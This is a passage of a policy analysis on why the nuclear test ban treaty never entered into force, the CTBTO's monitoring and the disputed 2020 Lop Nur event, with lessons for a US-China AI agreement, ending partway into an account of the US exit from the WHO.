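India had called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, but by the summer of 1996 it was the treaty's main opponent. It objected to the substance of the draft because it banned explosions but left the nuclear powers free to refine their weapons through simulations and laboratory experiments, and because it lacked the ten-year timetable for disarmament that India wanted. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that her country could not accept "any restraints on its capability" while others refused to give up their weapons.

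The third complaint was about Article XIV. In August Ghose told the Conference that it was unprecedented to deny a sovereign country the right to decide whether to consent to a treaty (United Nations press release, 1996). The legal argument was weak because every state remained free to decide, as Ramaker put on record, but the political argument was better because the list gave every supporter of the treaty a reason to press India indefinitely. At one heated session the British ambassador reportedly described India as "wriggling on the end of a hook".

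The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL, 1996). Later events support his view. India tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and Johnson cites reports that an Indian government that lasted less than two weeks had authorized tests in May 1996, during the talks.

Even so, the entry rule itself did some damage. India had been willing to host monitoring stations but withdrew them when Ramaker made hosting such stations the basis of the draft list. In *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, India's foreign minister, Gujral (1996), pointed out to parliament that the final wording of Article XIV came two days after this withdrawal and after India had announced that it would not join. The negotiators thus made the treaty's entry into force depend on India after it had already refused the treaty.

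India then blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia took an identical text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

### The nine holdouts

Five states have signed but never ratified. The United States signed on the first day, 24 September 1996, but its Senate refused consent to ratification three years later. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Nuclear Testing* that in 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN committee resolution supporting the treaty, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification".

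China also signed on the first day. For about a quarter of a century, it has said that it supports the treaty and that its legislature is reviewing the text. Outside analysts generally assume that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first, though it has not publicly set that condition.

Egypt says it will not ratify while Israel stays outside the NPT. Since the NPT already forbids Egypt to have nuclear weapons, the test ban would restrict it little further, and its ratification is more useful as leverage. Israel has questioned whether the verification system is ready, whether its neighbors will join, and whether it will have equal standing in the treaty's regional group for the Middle East and South Asia. Iran, which is in the same group, objects to Israel's place there. It also blames the nuclear-weapon states for failing to disarm and says they should ratify first.

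Russia is the only state that has withdrawn its ratification. It ratified the treaty in 2000 and reversed that decision in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify.

India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the treaty. India still objects that it does not lead to disarmament. Pakistan voted for the text in 1996 but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats understood to mean until India signed. North Korea says it needs nuclear weapons to deter the United States. In April 2018, as relations with Washington improved, it announced a halt to nuclear testing and promised to join international efforts to end all tests. Kim Jong Un declared at the end of 2019 that the country no longer felt bound by the halt, though it has not conducted a nuclear test since 2017.

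Several of the nine states are waiting for another of the nine to ratify. American ratification would remove Russia's stated reason for revoking its ratification, and probably China's unstated reason for not ratifying. It would do nothing to resolve the dispute between Egypt and Israel, and might do little to change India's position. Prospects were better in 1998, after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Both governments then indicated that they would sign by September 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty. Neither signed, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999.

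Indonesia showed that a holdout can change its position. It had long tied its decision on ratification to the American one, but in 2010 it announced that it would ratify without waiting for the United States. It did so in February 2012, and no other Annex 2 state has ratified since.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held no hearings on it for two years. In the summer of 1999 Democrats publicly demanded a vote. Republican opponents had counted the votes and knew they could defeat the treaty, so at the end of September the majority leader, Trent Lott, offered to hold a vote within about two weeks. The Democrats accepted before they understood how many votes they lacked.

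By then both sides expected the Senate to reject the treaty. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter in favor of one. But a postponement needed every senator's agreement, and a handful of conservatives refused. On 13 October the treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, including four from Republicans. Fifty-one senators voted against it, and one voted "present".

Opponents made two main arguments. The first was that other states could cheat. A very small explosion, or a larger one in an underground cavity that muffles the shock, might escape detection. Newspapers had just reported that the CIA did not think it could monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Critics added that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so Russia might interpret it as allowing tiny tests that the United States gave up.

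The second argument was about whether American weapons would remain reliable without testing. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was building a program of simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of aging warheads to replace the tests, but the program was years from complete. The directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that it was going well but that they could not guarantee its success. Clinton responded by promising to leave the treaty if the laboratories could no longer certify an essential weapon without testing it.

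The reliability argument has weakened over time. In *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Kimball (2026) notes that the laboratories have confirmed year after year that there is no technical reason to resume explosive tests. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association and is hardly neutral, but the laboratories' findings are a matter of record.

The argument that countries could cheat has held up better, because small nuclear tests are still hard to detect. The United States now accuses China of conducting one in 2020. Inspectors could investigate such an accusation on site only if the treaty were in force, so the Senate's refusal to ratify it helped preserve the weakness in verification that senators had complained about.

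The vote did not cancel the American signature, and the treaty went back to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where it remains. Barack Obama promised in Prague in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never got it to a vote. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not ask the Senate to act because it lacked the votes to pass, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

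### Russia takes back its ratification

On 5 October 2023, President Vladimir Putin told a conference in Sochi that Russia could "mirror" the United States by withdrawing its ratification, and left the matter to parliament. The speaker of the State Duma, the lower house, took it up the next day, and nearly all the deputies put their names to a bill. After that it went quickly:

| 2023 | Step | Vote |
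|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Duma, first reading | 412–0 |
| 18 October | Duma, second and third readings | 415–0 |
| 25 October | Federation Council, the upper house | 156–0 |
| 2 November | Putin signs the law | |

Russia's repeal of its ratification took 28 days from speech to signature. If the treaty had been in force, Article IX would have required Russia to give six months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and to explain what extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia only had to repeal its act of ratification and notify the UN.

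The Russian government presented revoking its ratification as a matter of equality with Washington, and officials said that Russia would test only if the United States did. Russia did not withdraw its signature, so it still has a signatory's general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It also kept its monitoring stations running, and it hosts 32 facilities, more than any country but the United States. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that Russia also kept its domestic legislation on carrying out the treaty.

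In practice, Russia therefore lost little and escaped few obligations by revoking its ratification. But it was the first state to reverse a ratification of this treaty, and nobody in either house of its parliament voted against doing so. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, rightly called it "a significant step in the wrong direction", though it only put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

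### The threats to test again

On 30 October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that other countries were testing and that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear what he meant. No country except North Korea had openly exploded a nuclear device since 1998, and the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear tests. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), readers largely took him to mean explosive tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plans for nuclear explosions.

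On 5 November, without waiting for clarification, Putin told his ministries and security services to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests. The defense minister, Andrei Belousov, had recommended getting the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya ready at once. Putin repeated that Russia would test only if others did.

American officials gave a fuller justification in February 2026, when they accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, which both deny. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired the same month. Kimball reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the energy department that maintains the warheads, plans in an internal document to "execute the President's directive" on testing before the end of 2028. It is unclear from the document whether that means an explosion.

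Tonga ratified the treaty in July 2026, completing its coverage of the Pacific region, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Tonga is not on the Annex 2 list, however, so the number of missing ratifications stayed at nine. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told a General Assembly meeting at the end of August that Tonga had brought total ratifications to 179. At the same meeting, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that even contemplating a return to testing was dangerous, Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

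In September, Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps toward an explosive test that year, but believed it was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing altogether (Vesti.ru, *Ульянов: Россия ответит, если США возобновят ядерные испытания*, 2026). He added that Russia was keeping to its moratorium and would respond if the United States or anyone else tested.

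Some Republicans would like to go further and withdraw the American signature. In 2019, Senator Tom Cotton and several colleagues asked Trump about "unsigning" the treaty. A president would only have to write to the UN Secretary-General that the United States does not intend to become a party, as the Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The United States would then no longer have a signatory's general duty not to undermine the test ban. No president had sent such a letter by October 2026, when the Arms Control Association still counted 188 signatories.

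### Whether the entry rule was to blame

Many of the treaty's supporters blame Article XIV. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* calls its provisions "onerous" and gives them as the reason the treaty is not in force. In Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), the Russian authorities instead blame the United States' unwillingness to accept international limits on itself. This explanation suits Russia, but it is plausible even without Russia's endorsement.

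One way to compare the two is to apply the rules that delegations proposed between 1993 and 1996, as Johnson records them, to the ratifications states have made.

| Rule | Who proposed it | Would the treaty now be in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 states | Australia, Indonesia | Yes |
| Any 75 states after five years, with a vote if a ratifier asked for one | Ramaker | Probably, since March 2002 |
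| 40 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Sweden | No: the United States, China and Russia are missing |
| The eight states with nuclear weapons in 1996 | Britain, informally | No: only Britain and France have ratified |
| The 44 in Annex 2 | Final text | No: nine are missing |

This assumes that states would have ratified at the same pace under any rule. Some might have hesitated if ratifying would soon have bound them.

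Of the 36 extra states on the list, only Egypt, Iran and North Korea have still not ratified the treaty. Even if the list had included only the eight states that the negotiators cared about, the treaty would be no closer to taking effect. Johnson mentions a reported Russian memo suggesting that Moscow would have accepted a rule requiring only the five nuclear-weapon states to ratify, but the treaty would not have taken effect under that rule either. It could have done so only under a rule that did not require the United States and China to ratify.

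Such a treaty would have had real inspectors and a functioning Executive Council, but no right to send those inspectors to Nevada or to China's test site at Lop Nur. Other treaties with lower thresholds have had the same trouble with powerful states, at least at the start:

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened | In force | Some states outside at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union | August 1963 | October 1963 | China, France |
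| NPT | The same three and any 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 | Russia, Iran, Israel |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | Any 60 | July 1998 | July 2002 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 | September 2017 | January 2021 | Every state with nuclear weapons |

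A low ratification threshold lets a treaty enter into force without some major powers, and whether they join later depends on what they lose by staying out. China and France joined the NPT in 1992, and Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within seven months of its entry into force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

The chemical weapons treaty is the best evidence that a treaty's entry rule can change a great power's mind. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify it on 31 October 1996, which meant it would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The Clinton administration could tell the Senate that this would happen with or without the United States, and that Americans would have no say in setting up the new organization if they were late. American chemical companies also stood to lose trade, because the treaty restricts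 sales of certain chemicals to states outside it. The Senate consented by 74 votes to 26, five days before the deadline. Two and a half years later, a Senate with a similar Republican majority faced no such deadline on the test ban treaty. That treaty could not take effect for any state without US ratification, so rejecting it did not risk leaving the United States out.

The ratification rule made it easier for states to refuse, but it was not why they wanted to. The arguments that won in the US Senate were about Russian cheating and American warheads, and they would have been the same under any threshold. The holdouts' conduct also fits this explanation, since the United States, Russia and China all say they have observed testing moratoriums since the 1990s and seem to value the freedom to resume testing more than testing itself. Britain and France, neither of which expected an arms race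 with the other, ratified together in 1998, which suggests that having nuclear weapons did not by itself prevent ratification.

### Choosing the states an AI agreement must wait for

This problem would be worse for an agreement to limit AI development. A nuclear test ban strengthens the norm against testing even without the United States and China, but limits on AI training that omitted them would leave out most of the compute. Neither government is likely to accept limits that do not apply to the other. An AI agreement would therefore have to wait for both to join, which would give each a veto whatever the text says.

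To avoid naming the countries that must join, negotiators might write a compute threshold modeled on the Paris climate agreement, which took effect once 55 parties with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. This would not work well with the present distribution of compute. The United States has 72% of recently added compute, so an agreement with any threshold above 28% could not take effect without it. China has only about 10%, so even a threshold of 85% could be met without China. Washington would not accept that, so the text would have to name China.

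It would be safer to require ratification from only two states and let Taiwan, South Korea and the other chip suppliers join later, even though a longer list would look fairer. Each government added to the list could ask for something in return, as Egypt has done over Israel, and Taiwan could not deposit a ratification at the UN even if it wanted to. The governments left off the list would need reasons to join quickly. One option, suggested by the chemical weapons treaty, is to restrict trade in AI chips with states that stay out. This would put pressure on buyers such as the United Arab Emirates, but almost none on the United States, whose companies design the best chips.

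For the two indispensable states, the closest precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. To take effect, it needed ratification only by the three powers that negotiated it, though any other state could join. It entered into force about two months after they signed it. It was also easier to agree on, because all three could keep testing underground and could monitor each other from a distance.

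Thirty-four US senators could block a treaty. A president could make an executive agreement with China without the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. China would therefore have reason to ask for a firmer commitment. Even a ratified treaty would offer limited assurance if other states still had to ratify it before it took effect, given how quickly Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty.

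A long wait for ratification would be harmful with a technology that changes as quickly as AI. In 1995 Austria proposed that the states that had ratified the test ban could decide to apply it provisionally if its entry into force was delayed. The United States objected that a provisional regime could not legally make a suspected violator admit inspectors. An AI agreement that depended on ratification in both capitals would need an answer to that objection from the day of signature, since companies would keep training models while ratification was pending.

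## What the test ban organization can do without a treaty in force

Since 1996 the CTBTO has built and run most of its monitoring network without a treaty in force. But without the power to inspect test sites, it could not resolve the American accusation that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020.

### A commission founded on signatures

Eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories created the Preparatory Commission by resolution at a meeting in New York, so no parliament had to ratify the treaty first. The CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) gives the Commission standing as an international organization, which lets it make agreements with governments. The Commission will hand its work over to a permanent organization once the treaty takes effect.

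CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that a state becomes a member by signing the treaty. The United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, therefore have the same vote as states that have ratified, unless they fall more than a year behind on their dues. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they have no vote. According to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a non-signatory that hosts a monitoring station may attend meetings about the network but may not take part in decisions.

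The Commission's members try to decide by consensus. If they fail, the chairman postpones the vote for 24 hours to seek a compromise. After that, two thirds of those voting can decide a question of substance, so no single state can block the Commission's work.

Signatories also have a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In September 2016, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat that purpose. Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) takes this as confirmation that all signatories already have a duty not to test. But until the treaty is in force, no state can use the treaty's procedures to make another state show that it has kept that duty.

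### The monitoring network and its record

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 had certification in February 2026, according to Floyd (2026).

| Technology | Planned facilities | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations, 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low sound in the atmosphere |
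| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |

The Commission pays for each station and certifies it once it meets the technical standards. A local institute usually operates the station. The data go to a center in Vienna, where software picks out possible events and analysts review them. All signatories can receive the raw data and the reviewed list. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that the treaty leaves the member states, rather than the center, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, which has probably made the network easier for them to accept.

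The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, as Floyd noted in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). Little more than half the network existed at the time of the first test, in October 2006, and the explosion was smaller than a kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT), but seismic stations still recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. The network found no such traces after the 2009 test, and it took 55 days to detect any after the 2013 test.

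This is a good record, but North Korea announced every one of these tests, so no one had to use the network's data to prove a test that a government denied.

The Commission also depends on governments that could stop cooperating. China signed the treaty in 1996, but the Commission did not certify a station there until the end of 2016. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons trial on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists, and within days several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary because the treaty was not in force. Some of the stations later resumed and began sending the missing data, but for a time other countries lacked measurements that might have helped explain the accident.

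### Inspections that exist only as exercises

Once the treaty is in force, any party will be able to request an on-site inspection. The 51-member Executive Council will have 96 hours to decide and will need at least 30 votes to approve it. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and can stay for up to 130 days if the Council lets them continue. They may search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction.

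For now the Commission can only practice on-site inspections. Its third large exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region of Namibia. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part, with some 150 tonnes of equipment and a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. The search area covered about 900 square kilometers, close to the legal maximum. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars.

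Floyd told Kommersant that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. The organizers planted evidence but used no nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the states that requested the inspection. An exercise like this can test equipment and bargaining over access, but the real Namibian government had invited everyone, and it is harder to rehearse an inspection of a nuclear power that does not want one.

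### The accusation over Lop Nur

China carried out its announced nuclear tests at Lop Nur, in the west of the country, until 1996. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, according to the text in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. DiNanno said that China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in an underground cavity to muffle the shock. The treaty's opponents in the Senate had warned about this method in 1999.

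Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued on 11 February that this showed the accusation was "completely groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

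On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Six days later in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion", the Star Tribune reported.

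In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd disclosed that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 universal time on the day in question. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that. Floyd said these data alone were not enough to assess the cause of the events with confidence.

Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the two events in his first statement. Floyd's two statements are compatible, since a signal can be real and still not look like a nuclear test. But Li had already cited the first statement as proof that no test took place. An organization that monitored AI would also have to word its findings carefully, because governments will treat "we detected nothing consistent with a violation" as proof that no violation occurred.

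### Why the data were inconclusive

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found a signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. An explosion tends to produce strong compressional waves because it pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake tends to produce stronger shear waves because rock slips sideways. The signal had strong compressional waves, which favors an explosion. But *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports NORSAR's warning that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute that a nuclear test had taken place.

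The location was also doubtful. The coordinates Floyd published are more than 100 kilometers from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). They are also about 59 kilometers from each other, which fits poorly with Yeaw's claim of a single explosion. But NORSAR thought the data could not establish the precise location, so the distances are weak evidence either way.

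Osugi reports that NORSAR's analysis puts the event at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT if it was an ordinary underground explosion. Decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, could have hidden a bigger one. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70, and estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for other rock. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and similar rock, so a decoupled test there would have a true yield of about 60 to 600 tonnes, which is consistent with the kind of test the United States described. The uncertainty matters militarily because the same study judged that tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs.

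A natural or industrial cause is also plausible. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings for signals resembling those of known events in the region. The CTBTO's reviewed list contained one event there over the three days around the alleged test, and that event was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's method found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the same part of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial activity. Analysts had not checked them, and Kitov did not identify any of them as the alleged test. But the region has many small tremors that never reach the official list.

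Other public evidence did not settle the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that date, though China would have tried to hide one from satellites too. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the alleged test. Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that the accusation was consistent with recent construction at Lop Nur and might be based on secret intelligence. Yeaw would not say whether it was based on such intelligence.

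### What an inspection could have added

If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, the United States could first have asked China for an explanation, which China would have had to give within 48 hours. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could have requested an inspection. Inspectors would have listened for the small aftershocks that follow an underground explosion and sampled gas from the soil. The best evidence would have been argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in rock. It occurs naturally only in small amounts, so a high reading close to a fresh cavity would have been hard to attribute to natural sources.

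Argon-37, a radioactive gas, has a half-life of 35 days. The United States made its accusation 2,055 days after the event, or almost 59 half-lives, when no argon-37 from a test would have been left to detect. Inspectors could still have looked for tunnels or, with the Council's approval, drilled for longer-lived debris. Piotrowski (2026), in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, judges that the elapsed time and the lack of an inspection make the dispute hard to resolve objectively.

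Even a prompt inspection might have failed. The two locations Floyd published are too far apart to fit in one inspection area, and the test site is farther still, so the United States would have had to choose where to look. China could also have restricted access to up to 50 square kilometers of the area. Finding nothing would not have cleared China, because the inspectors might have searched the wrong place.

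An inspection would also have needed the votes of 30 Council members. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira wrote before the 2026 NPT review conference that the NPT's non-aligned members were certain not to criticize China on the basis of American claims. Voting to find out the facts is easier than voting to condemn, but the United States could not have counted on 30 votes. If the test ban treaty had been in force, the United States would have had a procedure to use and China would have had a legal duty to cooperate, but this would not have guaranteed an answer.

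### Opening the test sites voluntarily

Governments could do some of this without the treaty. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, delivered in Geneva on 23 February, Floyd (2026) said that the network "was never meant to stand alone" and that states could take voluntary steps in the meantime. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira suggest that the nuclear powers consult each other about activities at their former test sites.

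The idea is at least two decades old. In remarks published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball recalled that campaigners proposed such measures at a 2005 conference on the treaty and that some governments dismissed them as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, said the United States was open to countries using radiation detectors to observe each other's underground experiments. These experiments use plutonium but are supposed to stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and nearby detectors could help confirm that they do.

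Osugi mentions a more modest measure from the treaty, under which China might announce chemical explosions above 300 tonnes in advance. This would not have covered an event that NORSAR put at 15 tonnes at most. Visits to test sites would be more useful, but the host decides which tunnels the visitors see, as with the voluntary offers to the IAEA. Visits could give some assurance about future experiments at known sites but could not show what happened in 2020.

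So far the United States and China have relied mostly on private talks and their own technology. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that American officials raised their suspicions about Chinese nuclear testing in confidential talks. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment meant to improve its detection of small nuclear tests.

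### Monitoring AI on signatures alone

The Preparatory Commission is a hopeful precedent for an AI agreement. Its founders set it up in eight weeks, and it has survived the US Senate's rejection of the treaty and Russia's withdrawal of ratification. Even in the dispute over Lop Nur, both sides relied on its work. Yeaw cited a reading from a Kazakh station in the CTBTO's network, and Li cited the organization's analysis. If the United States and China signed an agreement on AI, they could set up a similar commission at once and let it start monitoring before ratifying the agreement.

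But the precedent is weaker for AI, because no station in Kazakhstan could detect a Chinese training run. The network would need instruments or reports from inside American and Chinese data centers, and either government could cut them off, as Russia did with its radionuclide stations in 2019. Such a network might give useful reassurance while relations were good. It would be easy to disable in a crisis, although a sudden loss of data would itself be a warning.

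A monitoring commission is also unlikely to settle an accusation between the two countries. The CTBTO's network reliably detects large explosions, so the dispute arose over a small one. Outsiders can often find a large AI data center from satellite images or its electricity use, but they cannot tell from these whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Disputes over AI would probably be about how a large data center is being used, and about smaller, undeclared sites.

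An AI agreement could avoid part of the CTBTO's difficulty by allowing routine inspections from the day it is signed, without a vote on each one. The United States and China would both have to consent to this in advance, which neither has done for nuclear testing. They could also agree to preserve sealed records of large training runs from that day on. If an accusation came five years after the fact, inspectors would still have records to examine, at least for the declared data centers.

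## How the United States left the World Health Organization

On 22 January 2026 the United States announced that it had left the WHO, which it had helped to found. By then it had stopped paying, recalled its staff and stopped sending delegates. The WHO's other members have not accepted the departure, because the United States left with two years of dues unpaid. This is the clearest recent example of an AI power leaving one of the three bodies.

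### The right to leave that Congress reserved

The WHO Constitution has no withdrawal clause. Its drafters wanted every country to belong, because disease crosses borders, so they deliberately left one out. They did declare that a member could leave if it found a later amendment to the Constitution unacceptable.

In June 1948, the US Congress passed a joint resolution that authorized membership in the WHO but reserved the right to leave "on a one-year notice", provided that the United States met its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year", as quoted in Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* An early Senate draft had required only 90 days' notice. President Truman brought the United States into the WHO on the final terms, which the World Health Assembly accepted unanimously. Some delegations argued that every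 country should then have the same right, according to Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game*, but no other member got it.

The condition is ambiguous in two ways. The "current fiscal year" could be the year of the notice or the year the exit takes effect. Payment could be a precondition for leaving or a debt the United States would still owe after leaving. The word "provided" usually introduces a precondition, and the resolution's history supports that reading. In 1947 the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained that withdrawal included paying for the current year, so that the United States would not "abruptly upset" the WHO's finances.

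A separate question under American law is whether a president can use this right without Congress. The resolution reserved the right for "the United States" and did not name a branch of government. In 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* warned that courts might regard the question as political and decline to settle it.

### Two notices of withdrawal

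| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The first Trump administration gives a year's notice |
| 20 January 2021 | President Biden retracts it on his first day in office |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump orders withdrawal on his first day back |
| 22 January 2025 | The UN Secretary-General receives the new notice |
| 22 January 2026 | The year ends, and Washington declares the exit complete |
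| May 2026 | The World Health Assembly agrees to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues remain unpaid |

Biden reversed the decision to withdraw before anyone had to decide whether the 2020 notice was valid. Nhan Dan's *US has notified UN chief of withdrawal from WHO* reported that the UN's spokesman had already listed the conditions for American withdrawal in July 2020 as a year's notice and full payment of dues.

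In his 2025 order, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to pause all funding and recall all personnel "with all practicable speed", without waiting for the notice to expire. He also told them to look for partners that could take over the WHO's work, and told the secretary of state to stop negotiating on new pandemic rules. The WHO therefore lost American money and staff almost at once, although by Washington's own account the United States remained a member for another year.

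The United States did not attend the World Health Assembly in May 2025. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. sent a six-minute video inviting other governments to join the United States in creating "new institutions", according to Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly*.

Some technical contact continued. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, reported that American government scientists took part in the WHO's 2025 consultation on the composition of the seasonal flu vaccine, and that a senior official said such limited engagement might continue. By January 2026 the United States had also signed about 15 health agreements with individual countries, most of them in Africa. Fortune's *United States fully withdraws from WHO, United Nations health agency* (2026) reported that Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law,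 doubted that it could sign more than a couple of dozen and did not expect one with China, where many new viruses first appear.

### The unpaid dues

The WHO charged the United States $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, or $260.6 million in all. The Biden administration left office without paying the 2024 bill, consistent with the American habit of paying UN bodies late. The Trump administration then refused to pay for either year.

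Published estimates of the US debt to the WHO range from $133 million to $280 million. The WHO bills its larger members half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, which probably explains the spread. The lowest estimate seems to count only the dollar half, and the highest seem to convert the francs at a later exchange rate.

The State Department said in January 2026 that it would pay nothing before withdrawal, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The department holds that the 1948 arrangement does not make payment a condition of leaving, but Michigan Public (2026) noted that this contradicts the text. Gostin called leaving without paying "unlawful" but saw nothing to stop the president, since no lawsuit was pending and Congress was not acting. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a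 sovereign country is entitled to leave and that the WHO was being "somewhat juvenile".

The WHO has the stronger legal argument, but it has no way to make the United States pay. Article 75 of the WHO Constitution sends disputes over the constitution's meaning to the International Court of Justice if the World Health Assembly cannot settle them. A ruling would not bring back American funding or scientists, and a WHO victory might make it harder for a later president to rejoin.

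### How the WHO's members responded

The WHO's members avoided a direct ruling. In May 2025 the secretariat proposed leaving the matter to the Executive Board (WHO, *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations*, 2025). Before the Board met in February 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus sent it a report setting out the two ambiguities in the 1948 condition.

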